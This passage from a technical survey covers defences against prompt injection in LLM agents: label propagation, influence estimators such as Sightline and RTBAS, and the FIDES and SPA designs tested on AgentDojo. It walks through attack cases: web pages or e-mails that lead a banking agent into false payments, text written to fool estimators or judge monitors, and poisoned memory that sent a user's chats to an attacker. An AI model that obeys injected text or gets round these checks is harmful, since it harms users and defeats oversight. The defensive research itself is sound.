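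This solution works only if hidden data can't determine whether a label is public. In the flatmate example, the private balance determines whether the reminder is public, so testing that would reveal whether the account is overdrawn, even under the stricter rule.

If a programmer wrote the estimator in Garby and colleagues' language, its answer would carry the union label of everything it read. Any output released because of that answer would inherit the same label, so selective propagation would gain nothing. Releasing the output under a better label would require an explicit override, such as their endorsement operation for integrity or an equivalent for confidentiality. Their limit of $\log_2 n$ bits for a choice among $n$ fixed values matches the $\log_2 k$ bound above, so the program could count the bits each override releases.

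A system can also choose the label without reading restricted data. If the required label is known in advance, the application can skip the search, which also closes this leak. For example, an e-mail tool that always drafts from public inputs would treat the flatmate's reminder the same way whatever the balance. A less rigid option is a screener that is given only a fixed description of each region, such as "account record", and not its contents.

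### Integrity with two labels and with more

For integrity, the same formula has a milder consequence when there are only two labels. Let $T$ be the trusted text in the context, and let $q$ be the probability that the estimator chooses "trusted". An attacker can influence $q$ through untrusted text, but the probability of a particular trusted output is always

$$\Pr(\text{trusted}, y' \mid x, C) = q \cdot p(y' \mid x, T).$$

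Both labels admit all the trusted text, so the attacker can't remove any of it. Lowering $q$ makes every trusted output less likely by the same factor. A payment to the landlord therefore can't turn into a trusted payment to someone else. The attacker can only force the untrusted label, which blocks the payment.

This is close to the guarantee Garby and colleagues prove for their language, that hidden inputs can affect whether a program finishes but not what it returns. If a failed check ends the run, blocking a payment counts as not finishing. An attacker gains more control if the agent continues after a failed check. Suppose the user asks the agent to move 900 euros from savings and then pay the rent. An attacker who blocks only the transfer can cause the rent payment to overdraw the account, even though both actions are trusted.

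The argument fails in richer lattices. With the four labels of the rent example, both (trusted, public) and (trusted, private) count as trusted, but only the second admits private text. Suppose the user's request gives the amount and the landlord's account number, and the user's private note records that October's rent is already paid. Given both, the agent would point out that no payment is due. But a malicious web page could include text saying the note is out of date, which could lead the judge to list only the request. The program then hides the note along with the page, and the model pays the rent a second time. The payment is labeled (trusted, public) and passes the check. Although it contains nothing from the page, the page caused it by getting the trusted note hidden.

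Other lattices allow similar attacks. Siddiqui and colleagues mention labels that list the people who must authorise an action. Suppose a finance manager's document sets a spending limit and has a label that requires her approval. If an attacker causes the estimator to drop the document, the model writes the order without the limit, and the order no longer needs her approval.

Additional labels also give an observer more to learn from. Kozyri, Desharnais and Tawbi (2016), in *Block-safe Information Flow Control*, found that a system with two labels can leak information through the context in which it decides to block a program. With arbitrary labels, the labels involved in that decision can leak more.

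The four-label problem disappears if the system estimates influence only for integrity and keeps the union rule for confidentiality, as suggested earlier. In the example with the note, the estimator would choose between (trusted, private) and (untrusted, private). Both labels admit all the trusted text, so the two-label argument applies again. The union rule also stops the private balance from making an e-mail public, but it blocks some harmless e-mails.

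### Conditions outside the model

Regeneration depends on correct input labels, because it treats any input the labels admit as safe. In one AgentDojo office task, text written by the user contained a possible injection. RTBAS had labeled all the user's text as trusted, so it did not track the injection.

The first run must also have no side effects. Discarding a payment call is useless if the tool has already made the payment. Read-only calls can also do harm, for example by opening a web page whose address contains the user's balance. The program therefore has to regenerate and check each tool call before running it, instead of waiting for the agent's final answer. The same applies to the draft that the RTBAS attention screener needs.

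Retrieval can undermine the argument before the estimator runs. Many systems fetch a fixed number of documents, so a restricted document can displace a permitted one. An attacker who floods a mailbox with messages could push a trusted message out of the search results. Removing the untrusted messages afterwards doesn't bring the trusted one back, so the attack works even in a two-label lattice. The program can prevent this by repeating the search over only the documents that the chosen label admits.

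Replacing each hidden message with a placeholder can still leak a little information, because the model can count the placeholders and their number could affect its output. The program can avoid this by deleting the messages without a trace or by always using the same number of placeholders.

Finally, tools must preserve labels when they store data. If one tool can send private messages and another returns sent messages as public, an agent could send a private message to the user's own account and read it back as public text. Adding the label of the second call to its result doesn't help, because that call may itself be public. Integrity has the same problem. If a user approves adding a payee whose account number came from an untrusted page, and the bank's tool later returns the payee list as trusted, regeneration will admit the attacker's number. The tool has to store the untrusted label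 with the number or label the whole list untrusted.

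## When the estimate is wrong or an attacker steers it

Regeneration makes a wrong estimate fairly harmless, because the model generates the new output without the inputs whose labels the program dropped. A simpler system keeps the agent's original output and gives it the reduced label. Xu and colleagues tested their influence estimator, Sightline, in this kind of system. If such a system fails to detect the influence of the page about repairs, a payment to the page's false account number passes the check as trusted. Under-tainting is then a security failure that no later step corrects.

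### Every dropped label is a downgrade

Garby and colleagues' endorsement operation has a counterpart for confidentiality called declassification, which releases secret data. Security researchers call both operations downgrading. A system that drops a label from an existing output also downgrades that output, based on the estimator's result.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, prove a theorem that supports reviewing explicit downgrades by hand. In a program that passes their type checker, an attacker who can rewrite all untrusted variables and read all public ones can achieve no more than a much weaker attacker who can interact with the program only at its downgrading statements. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those statements. With an influence estimator, any model output may be a downgrade, so reviewers would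 have to judge how the estimator will behave on future inputs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the mechanism that propagates labels as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. An estimator that drops labels is also part of that base, even though it is usually a language model or a statistic computed from one.

Robust declassification defines a downgrade as safe if an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers give `p := u * s` as a violation, where `p` is public, `s` is secret and `u` is an untrusted variable that starts at zero. An attacker who only watches sees zero, but one who sets `u` to 1 reads the secret. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) states the condition over two runs, requiring that different attacks lead to the same declassifications, with the same content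 and timing.

An estimator that reads untrusted text can easily violate this condition. Suppose the agent writes a message to the flatmate that alludes to the user's overdraft. If a sentence on a web page can make the estimator overlook the bank's record, an attacker can add that sentence to get the message labeled public and sent. Without it, the message would be blocked.

For integrity, the matching condition is transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could already read it. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction in which Bob, who can't see Alice's bid, submits "Alice's bid plus one" and wins at the lowest possible price. An e-mail could similarly tell a banking agent to transfer the customer's entire balance. The sender doesn't know the balance, but an estimator that looks for copied text would still endorse the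 amount because every digit comes from the bank's own record.

In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) judge downgrading by what it lets an attacker learn and which trusted data it lets the attacker affect. An estimator's benchmark score does not measure either of these.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

A propagation rule is sound if it labels every forbidden dependence, whatever the inputs are. A benchmark measures how often the estimator is right on a sample of inputs, but an attacker chooses the input. If an attacker sends 20 different messages and the estimator has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it misses at least one with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. An attacker who finds out which message worked can use it again.

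An average can also hide failures in the arguments that matter most. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, study a detector that scores each argument of a tool call by its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. Arguments that score below a threshold pass. Let $p_r$ be the share of all arguments with role $r$, such as "target" for recipients and accounts, and let $V(r)$ be the share of those arguments that an attacker changed and the program let through. The overall rate is $\sum_r p_r V(r)$, so if it is at most $\alpha$, then

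$$V(r) \le \frac{\alpha}{p_r}.$$

Targets made up about 12% of the arguments, so an overall limit of 1% allows a rate of about 8% among targets. On InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections, a single threshold kept the overall rate at 2.9%, under its limit of 10%, but it let through every target that an attacker had changed.

Rahman and colleagues therefore give each role its own threshold and limit. With a limit of 2% for targets, the measured rate was at most 0.3% for all six models they tested. But a 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration examples of the role, and no calibration set had more than 22 credentials. So they pooled credentials with other high-risk roles, and the guarantee holds only for the pool as a whole.

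Even a limit for one role can hide a total failure, because $V(r)$ also counts arguments that nobody attacked. Attackers targeted roughly nine in ten of the benchmark's target arguments, but in a bank where they target one payment in 200, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version calibrated only on attacked arguments, which avoids this problem. A guarantee for each input would be better still, but *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact one is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions.

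### How errors accumulate

Agents work in many steps. If an estimator misses an influence in 5% of steps, independently each time, the probability of at least one miss in ten steps is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If the estimator misses 1% of the time at each step and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. Keeping the ten-step risk at 1% would require a miss rate of at most about 0.1% per step.

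Treating misses as independent is a simplification. The share of ten-step runs with at least one miss could range from 5%, if all the misses fell in the same runs, to 50%, if no two fell in the same run. Xu and colleagues observe that true influences at the same place in a program tend to be missed together, because the prompts share a template. A run with one miss may therefore contain several.

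A single lost label also affects everything the agent later derives from the output. Suppose the agent summarises the page about repairs in a note, including the false account number, and the estimator misses the page's influence, so the note is labelled trusted. A week later, the agent reads the note and pays that account. The estimator correctly finds that the payment depends on the note, but the payment is still labelled trusted because the note is trusted and the page is no longer in the context.

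*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires labels to persist across sessions, but this also preserves wrong labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which text from an untrusted document or website entered the app's "Memories" feature, and the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker. The attack did not involve an influence estimator, but a memory wrongly labeled as trusted would create the same opportunity.

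The 40% is the probability of a miss, which can cause harm only if no other input supplies the same label and the output reaches a sink. A lost label causes no error message. Over-tainting spreads in the same way, but someone may notice it because it eventually blocks an action.

### Hiding an influence and forcing over-tainting

An attacker may want the estimator to miss an influence so that a payment or a leak passes the check. This doesn't require a hidden command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of product reviews written to make a shopping agent misjudge quality. The agent has to read reviews to choose a product, and an estimator that searches for instructions would find none in them.

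An attacker may also want to cause so much over-tainting that the agent becomes useless. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that this is possible and call it a degradation of service attack. Someone who can add untrusted documents can add distracting ones that prevent the system from improving the label.

More accurate estimates wouldn't solve this problem, because the attacker can actually influence the output. If a stranger's e-mails about the rent lead the agent to discuss them in its payment message, the message does depend on them, and "untrusted" is the correct label. A screener has an advantage here because it can leave the e-mails out before the agent writes anything.

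An attacker who forces over-tainting can't make the label stricter than the union rule would, so the attack only removes the benefit of selective propagation. That can still harm a customer who relies on automatic payments. If the system asks the user for confirmation, an attacker could also trigger many needless prompts to wear down the user's attention before a real attack.

### How exposed each estimator is

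Exposure depends on what the estimator reads when it decides, and on how much of that an attacker controls.

| Estimator | What it reads | What an attacker can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Screener with fixed descriptions | Descriptions such as "account record", no contents | Which kinds of regions are present |
| Removal of all untrusted text at once | The original output and the trusted inputs | The original output |
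| Removal of one region at a time | The original output and all other regions | The output and the other untrusted regions |
| Attention or gradients | Numbers the model computes from the full context | The text behind those numbers |
| Introspection or a judge model | The full context, as language | The evidence and how the model interprets it |

Removing all untrusted text at once leaves an attacker few ways to steer the estimate, because the attacker can then influence only the original output. Suppose a program reruns the agent on trusted inputs alone and requires the same payment recipient and amount. A false account number then passes only if the trusted inputs also lead to it. The likelihood test is weaker because it averages over the whole output, and the attacker may influence the output's length and wording.

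A judge model is more exposed because it reads the attacker's text and is built to respond to text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a second language model used as a monitor remains vulnerable to inputs designed to exploit gaps in its reasoning.

An attacker can't change an attention score by argument, but the score still depends on the untrusted text. Xu and colleagues prove that low scores don't rule out influence. They construct an attention head that gives a region a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, although changing the region would flip the output. They also prove that GIF's signal vanishes as the model becomes confident, even when the input decides the output. The earlier two-token calculation suggested this, and their proof covers whole vocabularies. The attention example is extreme. In their data for Qwen3-8B, at least 11 heads gave each of the 11,746 true influences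 a weight of 1% or more. But those inputs came from ordinary programs, and no attacker had tried to lower the weights.

On learned defences in general, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that persistent attackers have consistently found ways around them.

### What Sightline's calibration guarantees

Sightline is the most thorough attempt so far to state how often an influence estimator misses an input that influenced the output. It runs a model once over a recorded prompt and output and measures how much attention each head gives to each value that the program inserted into the prompt. For every head, it records the average, the peak and the value's share of the head's attention to the prompt, which gives 3,456 numbers per value for Qwen3-8B. A logistic regression trained on labeled calls combines these numbers into one score, and values that score below a threshold lose their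 security label.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score. Xu and colleagues group the calls by repository family, meaning a code repository and its forks, and draw one true influence at random from each of $n$ families. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

With 1,000 families and $\alpha = 1\%$, $k$ is 10. If the next family is exchangeable with these, meaning that the order of arrival carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. At most 10 of those places lie below the threshold, so the probability of a miss is at most $10/1001$, just under 1%.

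This bounds only the chance of missing a true influence, averaged over the places where programs call a model and over possible calibration sets. It doesn't limit over-tainting or guarantee a low miss rate in any particular application. An estimator that missed no influences in 99 applications and all of them in the hundredth would meet the 1% limit, even if the hundredth application made payments.

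Xu and colleagues took the calibration prompts from the 2,103 repository families mentioned earlier. They couldn't record real inputs at scale, so a language model reconstructed plausible values from the code. Three language models then independently judged whether each output visibly reflected each value, and the majority decided. The 1% limit therefore applies to influences that these judges could recognise. The judges agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. As a separate check, the researchers planted unique names and numbers in prompts, and Sightline caught all 476 cases in which an output repeated one.

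They randomly split the families in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. They also calibrated on an older collection of repositories. The table gives the share of needless labels that each method removed at a limit of 1%.

| Model | Sightline | Best competing method | Sightline, calibrated on the older collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
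| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 43.8% |

When calibrated on the same collection, every method missed about 1% of true influences, as the theorem predicts for any score. With a poor score, calibration achieves this rate by keeping many needless labels (over-tainting). If more than 1% of true influences score close to zero, the threshold must also be close to zero, so almost every value keeps its label. GIF removed at most 12% of needless labels for this reason.

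Some outputs also have a higher miss rate than the average. In a separate analysis with Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues calibrated the methods to miss 5% of all influences. Among the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident, Sightline missed 10.1% and GIF missed 27.4%. An account number copied by an agent may well be in this group. With a separate threshold for each level of confidence and a 1% limit on misses, Sightline missed less than 1% in every group and still removed 42.5–61.0% of needless labels, depending on the model.

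Xu and colleagues also replayed tool calls by a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, this time with a limit of 5%. Sightline removed half of the needless labels and missed 3.9% of true influences. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 cases, though, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The attacks targeted the agent, and none was designed to deceive Sightline.

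An attacker who writes text for that purpose breaks the sampling assumption. The new call is no longer a random draw from the source that supplied the calibration data. Rahman and colleagues state how much a guarantee of this kind can weaken. If the calibration data come from a distribution $P$ and the new cases from $Q$, the error rate is at most

$$\alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV is again the total variation distance. A distance of 0.2 raises a 1% limit to 21%. If attacked inputs look nothing like the calibration data, the distance approaches 1 and the bound is useless. Calibrating on the older collection tests a change of programs, which is a much milder change than an adversary.

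Rahman and colleagues tested a threshold fixed in advance on a kind of attack that the calibration data didn't contain. It let through 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced this to 0.06% or less, but with the least informative detector the program then changed or blocked 84% of harmless arguments. Recalibration also requires labeled examples of the new attack, so someone has to discover it first.

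### Whether to accept an unsound estimate

One argument for unsound estimates is that the sound alternatives work badly. Askarov and Myers considered strict noninterference too inflexible for realistic applications long before Costa and colleagues rejected it for agents. Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that asking the user about everything also works badly. An estimator that catches 95% or 99% of influences looks far better than either. Xu and colleagues add that static analysis tools already trade some soundness for precision, and that Sightline at least quantifies what it misses.

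A simple calculation seems to support this view. Suppose that attackers target one payment in 10,000, each successful attack steals 900 euros, and the estimator misses 1% of attacks. Skipping the confirmation prompt then costs

$$0.0001 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 900 = 0.0009 \text{ euros}$$

per payment, which is surely less than the user's time is worth. But attackers respond to what works. If they find text that the estimator always misses, the cost rises to 9 cents. If their success then leads them to target one payment in 100, it rises to 9 euros.

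For irreversible actions, an estimate is therefore better used to explain a warning than to suppress it. The program still checks the union label, but it adds a sentence to the prompt, such as "The account number appears to come from a web page about repairs." This helps with the earlier problem that a prompt looks the same whether the page is harmless or malicious. The estimate can also rank warnings or help investigators after the fact, which is the role *Ghost in the Agent* gives NeuroTaint.

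A manipulated estimate can still mislead the user. A prompt that wrongly attributes the account number to the bank's record would reassure them, and a warning at the bottom of a long list would probably go unnoticed. The prompt should therefore also include facts that a fixed program can establish, such as that the account number differs from last month's.

For actions that are easy to undo, such as adding a calendar entry, a system could reasonably skip the prompt based on the estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would require an explicit policy to authorise this exception. The entry should still keep the union label, because the agent may later read an account number from it and make an irreversible payment.

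## Precision gained, its cost, and designs that need no estimate

Selective propagation is worthwhile only if agents complete more tasks with it than under the union rule. Zhong and colleagues measured this by running RTBAS on all four AgentDojo suites, with GPT-4o as the agent. They labelled text from outside sources as untrusted and required trusted input for tools with serious side effects, such as send_money. They paired every user task with every injection task in its suite, which gave 629 attack cases: 144 in banking, 140 in travel, 105 in Slack and 240 in workspace, the suite of office tasks. They report 79 user tasks in the text, but the suites in their table add up to 97, which matches Costa and colleagues' total for AgentDojo.

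### RTBAS on AgentDojo

The experiment had no user who could confirm a call. When a check failed, the program skipped the call, so a task could fail because of a correct label as well as a needless one.

Zhong and colleagues compared their two screeners with three simpler defences. The first was the union rule, and the second hid everything that wasn't both trusted and public. The third, AgentDojo's tool filter, asks a language model which tools the user's request needs and removes the others before the agent starts.

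Without attacks, the agent's utility (the share of user tasks it completed) was 10% lower with the judge than with no defence, and 7.4% lower with the attention screener. The tool filter raised utility slightly. On travel and workspace tasks, the screeners did better than every other method and beat the undefended agent by 5% on average. Hiding irrelevant text may have helped by removing distractions, but 5% of 60 tasks is three tasks, so the gain could also be due to chance.

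Under attack, utility fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the attention screener. The abstract gives a single figure of 2%. Injections make even an undefended agent worse at its task, so the smaller losses don't mean that the screeners worked better under attack. In Costa and colleagues' runs, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 93% of Slack tasks without attacks and 68% with them.

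RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. One workspace case escaped tracking because the injected text carried a trusted label, as described earlier.

On the banking suite, both screeners roughly doubled the price and time per task. With the tool filter, tasks were only 12% slower than with no defence and 41% cheaper, presumably because the agent had fewer tool descriptions to process. But the filter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. In Costa and colleagues' tests, 20 injections succeeded against the tool filter, compared with 152 against the undefended agent.

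GPT-4o was released in 2024, so these figures may not hold for current models. Štorek and colleagues ran AgentDojo on newer open models, but they measured how well attention scores detect injected text, not how many tasks an agent completes with a screener.

The agent did worst on the Slack suite, completing 33% of tasks with the attention screener and 22% with the judge, less than half the average across suites. Both screeners still beat the union rule and the rule that hides everything. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low scores to the tasks, which often require the agent to read an untrusted website and then act on it or post a summary of it in a channel.

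### False and real dependence

A label can block a harmless action for two reasons. If untrusted text is in the context but does not influence the action, the dependence is false, and a better estimator can remove it. If the action needs the untrusted text, the dependence is real and the label is correct.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of real dependence. A user asks an agent to look up recipes for lamington cakes and buy any special ingredients. The agent fetches a recipe page and orders cocoa powder, icing sugar and desiccated coconut. The shopping list comes from the page, so whoever controls the page can choose what the user buys. A perfect estimator would label this purchase untrusted, just as the union rule does, and Zhong and colleagues leave the decision to the user.

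To see how common each situation is, it helps to separate what an action contains from the decision to take it. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks in this way. Forwarding three e-mails to a colleague takes the same tool calls whatever the e-mails contain. Summarising them first also takes a fixed sequence of calls, but a model has to read the e-mails. Creating a calendar event only if one of them requests a meeting is different, because the e-mails then determine which calls the agent makes. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, the classification is:

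| Suite | Fixed calls, no reading needed | Fixed calls, but a model must read the data | Data determines the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |

In Slack, a model must read the data in 17 of the 21 tasks, and in nine of those the data also determines the calls, so an estimator has little false dependence to remove. In travel and workspace, where RTBAS did best, the data determines the calls in only 4 of 60 tasks. The classification is a rough guide to real dependence on untrusted text, because some of the data is trusted and some tasks require only an answer to the user.

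### FIDES: hiding untrusted data in variables

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, doesn't estimate influence. Instead, it controls what the planning model, which chooses the tool calls, can read. When a tool returns a value $v$, the program compares its label with the label $\ell_h$ of the history. If

$$\ell(v) \not\sqsubseteq \ell_h,$$

the program stores the value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The label of the history stays the same. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, and the program fills in the contents when it makes the call.

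In the rent example, the page about repairs would become a variable. The payment would keep the label (trusted, private), and nobody would have to determine whether the page influenced it.

If the task needs information from a variable, the planning model can send a question to an isolated model that has no tools. The program stores the answer in another variable, with the joined labels of everything the isolated model read. The planning model can also inspect a variable directly, but this raises the label of the history.

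Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to book a particular hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4. The program stores the hotel's reviews and rating in a variable. The isolated model reads them and outputs "true", and the planning model inspects only that output before it books the room. Someone who manipulates the reviews can influence whether the agent makes the booking, but can't change the dates or add a payment. The program can restrict the isolated model to "true" or "false", which gives the output a data type that a policy can accept, as in the waiver case.

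The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks. Each average gives the four suites equal weight.

| Model and method | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, union rule | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, undefended | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
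| o1, union rule | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, raised the average by 11 points with FIDES but by less than 3 points with the union rule. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or fetched untrusted data that the task didn't require. The union rule did well on travel tasks because the policies let many travel tools use untrusted input as long as no confidential data leaks.

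The agent completed some of the tasks by lucky guesses. In one banking task, the user asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the model because they were untrusted. The model judged one transaction suspicious because of its large amount, and changed the password without reading the description.

Costa and colleagues excluded by hand some attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful, such as injections that made the agent recommend a place to visit but didn't change its tool calls. After these exclusions, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the union rule with policy checks, while 21 succeeded against FIDES without them.

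Their choice of labels and policies made these results easier to get. They labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which an operator couldn't do for unknown attacks. Zhong and colleagues assigned labels without reference to specific test cases, and their tracking missed one case.

The policy for tools such as send_money checked the label of the decision to make the call but not the labels of its arguments. If the planning model passed a variable containing a false account number from a web page straight to send_money, the payment would go through. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter policy that requires trusted arguments, which a bank would need. Their experiments also omitted forced output types, so the scores don't measure how much the hotel example's true-or-false answers would help.

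### SPA: checking the whole plan first

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) separates planning from data even more strictly. Its planning model never reads a tool result, trusted or untrusted. For each user request, it writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored value, calling a tool, querying an isolated model, displaying text, branching, and looping over a list. A fixed program checks the plan before running any of it.

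Each tool has a preset label for its results, so the program can calculate labels before the data exists. For a call to tool $t$ with arguments $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ inside a branch, it computes

$$\ell = \ell(\text{condition}) \sqcup \bigsqcup_i \ell(x_i)$$

and accepts the call only if $\ell \sqsubseteq P(t)$. If any tool call fails the check, the program rejects the whole plan. The model doesn't get a second attempt, so it can't keep revising a plan until an unsafe version passes.

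When a user asks the agent to pay the rent unless the landlord has waived it, this check catches the dependence that influence tests can miss. The payment is inside a branch that depends on the untrusted inbox, so the program labels the payment untrusted and rejects the plan. It does this before reading the inbox, so the result is the same whether or not a waiver exists, and the rejection reveals nothing about the user's mail.

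Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model gpt-5.4-nano on a newer version of AgentDojo that pairs the 97 tasks with 949 attacks. Turning on the label check reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0% and the number of successful attacks from four to zero. The check rejected about 53% of plans, typically because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input.

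The label check therefore lowered utility by 24 points to stop four attacks, but this comparison understates its value. Most AgentDojo attacks try to make the agent take extra steps, which a fixed plan already prevents. An attack that puts a false account number in an invoice needs no extra step, so only the label check would stop the payment.

SPA also keeps labels on stored results, which addresses the earlier problem of a false account number in a saved note. When the user makes another request, the planning model receives a description of each stored result, such as "details of the invoice", but not its contents. The program restores the original label when a plan uses the result.

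To test this memory, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations with several requests. Without the label check, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks when the planning model saw only descriptions of the stored contents and 65.9% when it also saw the contents themselves. With the label check added, the descriptions-only version completed 35.3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the strict integrity rule rather than from hiding the stored text. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost utility by setting separate integrity requirements for each argument and by allowing explicit endorsement.

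These scores can't be compared directly with those for RTBAS or FIDES because the three experiments used different labels and policies, and SPA also used a different model and a newer version of the benchmark.

### Tasks that separate the designs

The table compares the designs on five tasks. It assumes that the policy normally requires trusted input for payments, purchases and messages, that the estimates in RTBAS are correct, and that FIDES can apply a separate rule to each argument.

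| Task | RTBAS | FIDES | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a dripping tap, then pay the rent | Completes both | Completes both | Completes both |
| Summarise three outside e-mails and send the summary to a colleague | Asks the user | Sends it if the policy accepts untrusted message text | Rejects the plan |
| Buy the ingredients listed on a recipe page | Asks the user | Buys them if the policy accepts an untrusted shopping list | Rejects the plan |
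| Pay the rent unless the inbox contains a waiver | Asks the user | Pays if the policy accepts a yes-or-no answer | Rejects the plan |
| Search repair forums, choosing each step from the last page, then pay the rent on a later request | Completes both | Searches, but can't pay | Pays, but can't do the search |

FIDES can send the e-mail summary without prompting the user because the planning model chooses the recipient without reading the e-mails. RTBAS gives the whole tool call one label, so the untrusted summary makes the recipient untrusted too. An estimator that labelled each argument separately could avoid this, but the system would also have to regenerate the recipient without the e-mails.

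Selective propagation has a clear advantage in the forum search. With FIDES, the planning model has to read the forum pages to choose each step, so the history becomes untrusted and stays untrusted. RTBAS can hide the pages again before the agent writes the payment. SPA can pay because it makes a new plan for each request, but it can't plan an open-ended search in advance. This limitation applies even to trusted data: if a bank record contains something the plan doesn't cover, the planning model can't read it and revise the plan.

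### Restricting the inputs in advance

Siddiqui and colleagues concede that an application can skip their search if it knows the required label in advance, and retrieve only the documents that label allows. The policy often provides this label for an agent's tool calls. For example, the label on a send_money payment may be at most (trusted, private), so the program can give the model the user's request and the bank's record and leave out the page about repairs.

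With correct input labels, no estimator can give the model more material for a payment that passes the check without the user's approval. RTBAS lets a call to tool $t$ through automatically only if $\ell \sqsubseteq P(t)$, so $P(t)$ admits everything that $\ell$ admits:

$$C_{|\ell} \subseteq C_{|P(t)}.$$

A model given $C_{|P(t)}$ therefore receives everything it would have received under RTBAS, and possibly more. The program doesn't need a screener for such a call, and fixing the label in advance also prevents the leak described earlier.

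The RTBAS experiment included a crude version of this approach, the rule that hid everything that wasn't trusted and public. That rule did worse than the screeners in travel, workspace and Slack, probably because it hid untrusted text even when the agent only had to answer a question. A better version would restrict inputs only for guarded calls. But an agent normally chooses a tool and its arguments in the same step, so the program can't select the right restriction in advance.

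One solution is to let the model propose a call from the full context, discard it if it uses a guarded tool, and have the model write its next step again from $C_{|P(t)}$. An injected e-mail could still trigger this restricted run, but the model would see only the user's request and the bank's record, and neither contains an instruction to pay a stranger. To protect confidentiality, the program would have to start the restricted run regardless of what the private data contains, as in the example of the flatmate's reminder.

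An estimate is still useful when nobody knows where the output will go, as with the cached answers and forwarded e-mails mentioned earlier. It can also help detect when the admitted inputs aren't enough. Without the recipe page, a model might write a shopping list from general knowledge, which could work for lamingtons but probably not for a recipe a friend posted online. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that their method can also measure the loss of utility for a given label. Before the purchase, the program could measure how much less probable the original shopping list becomes without the page and, if the drop is large, consult the user.
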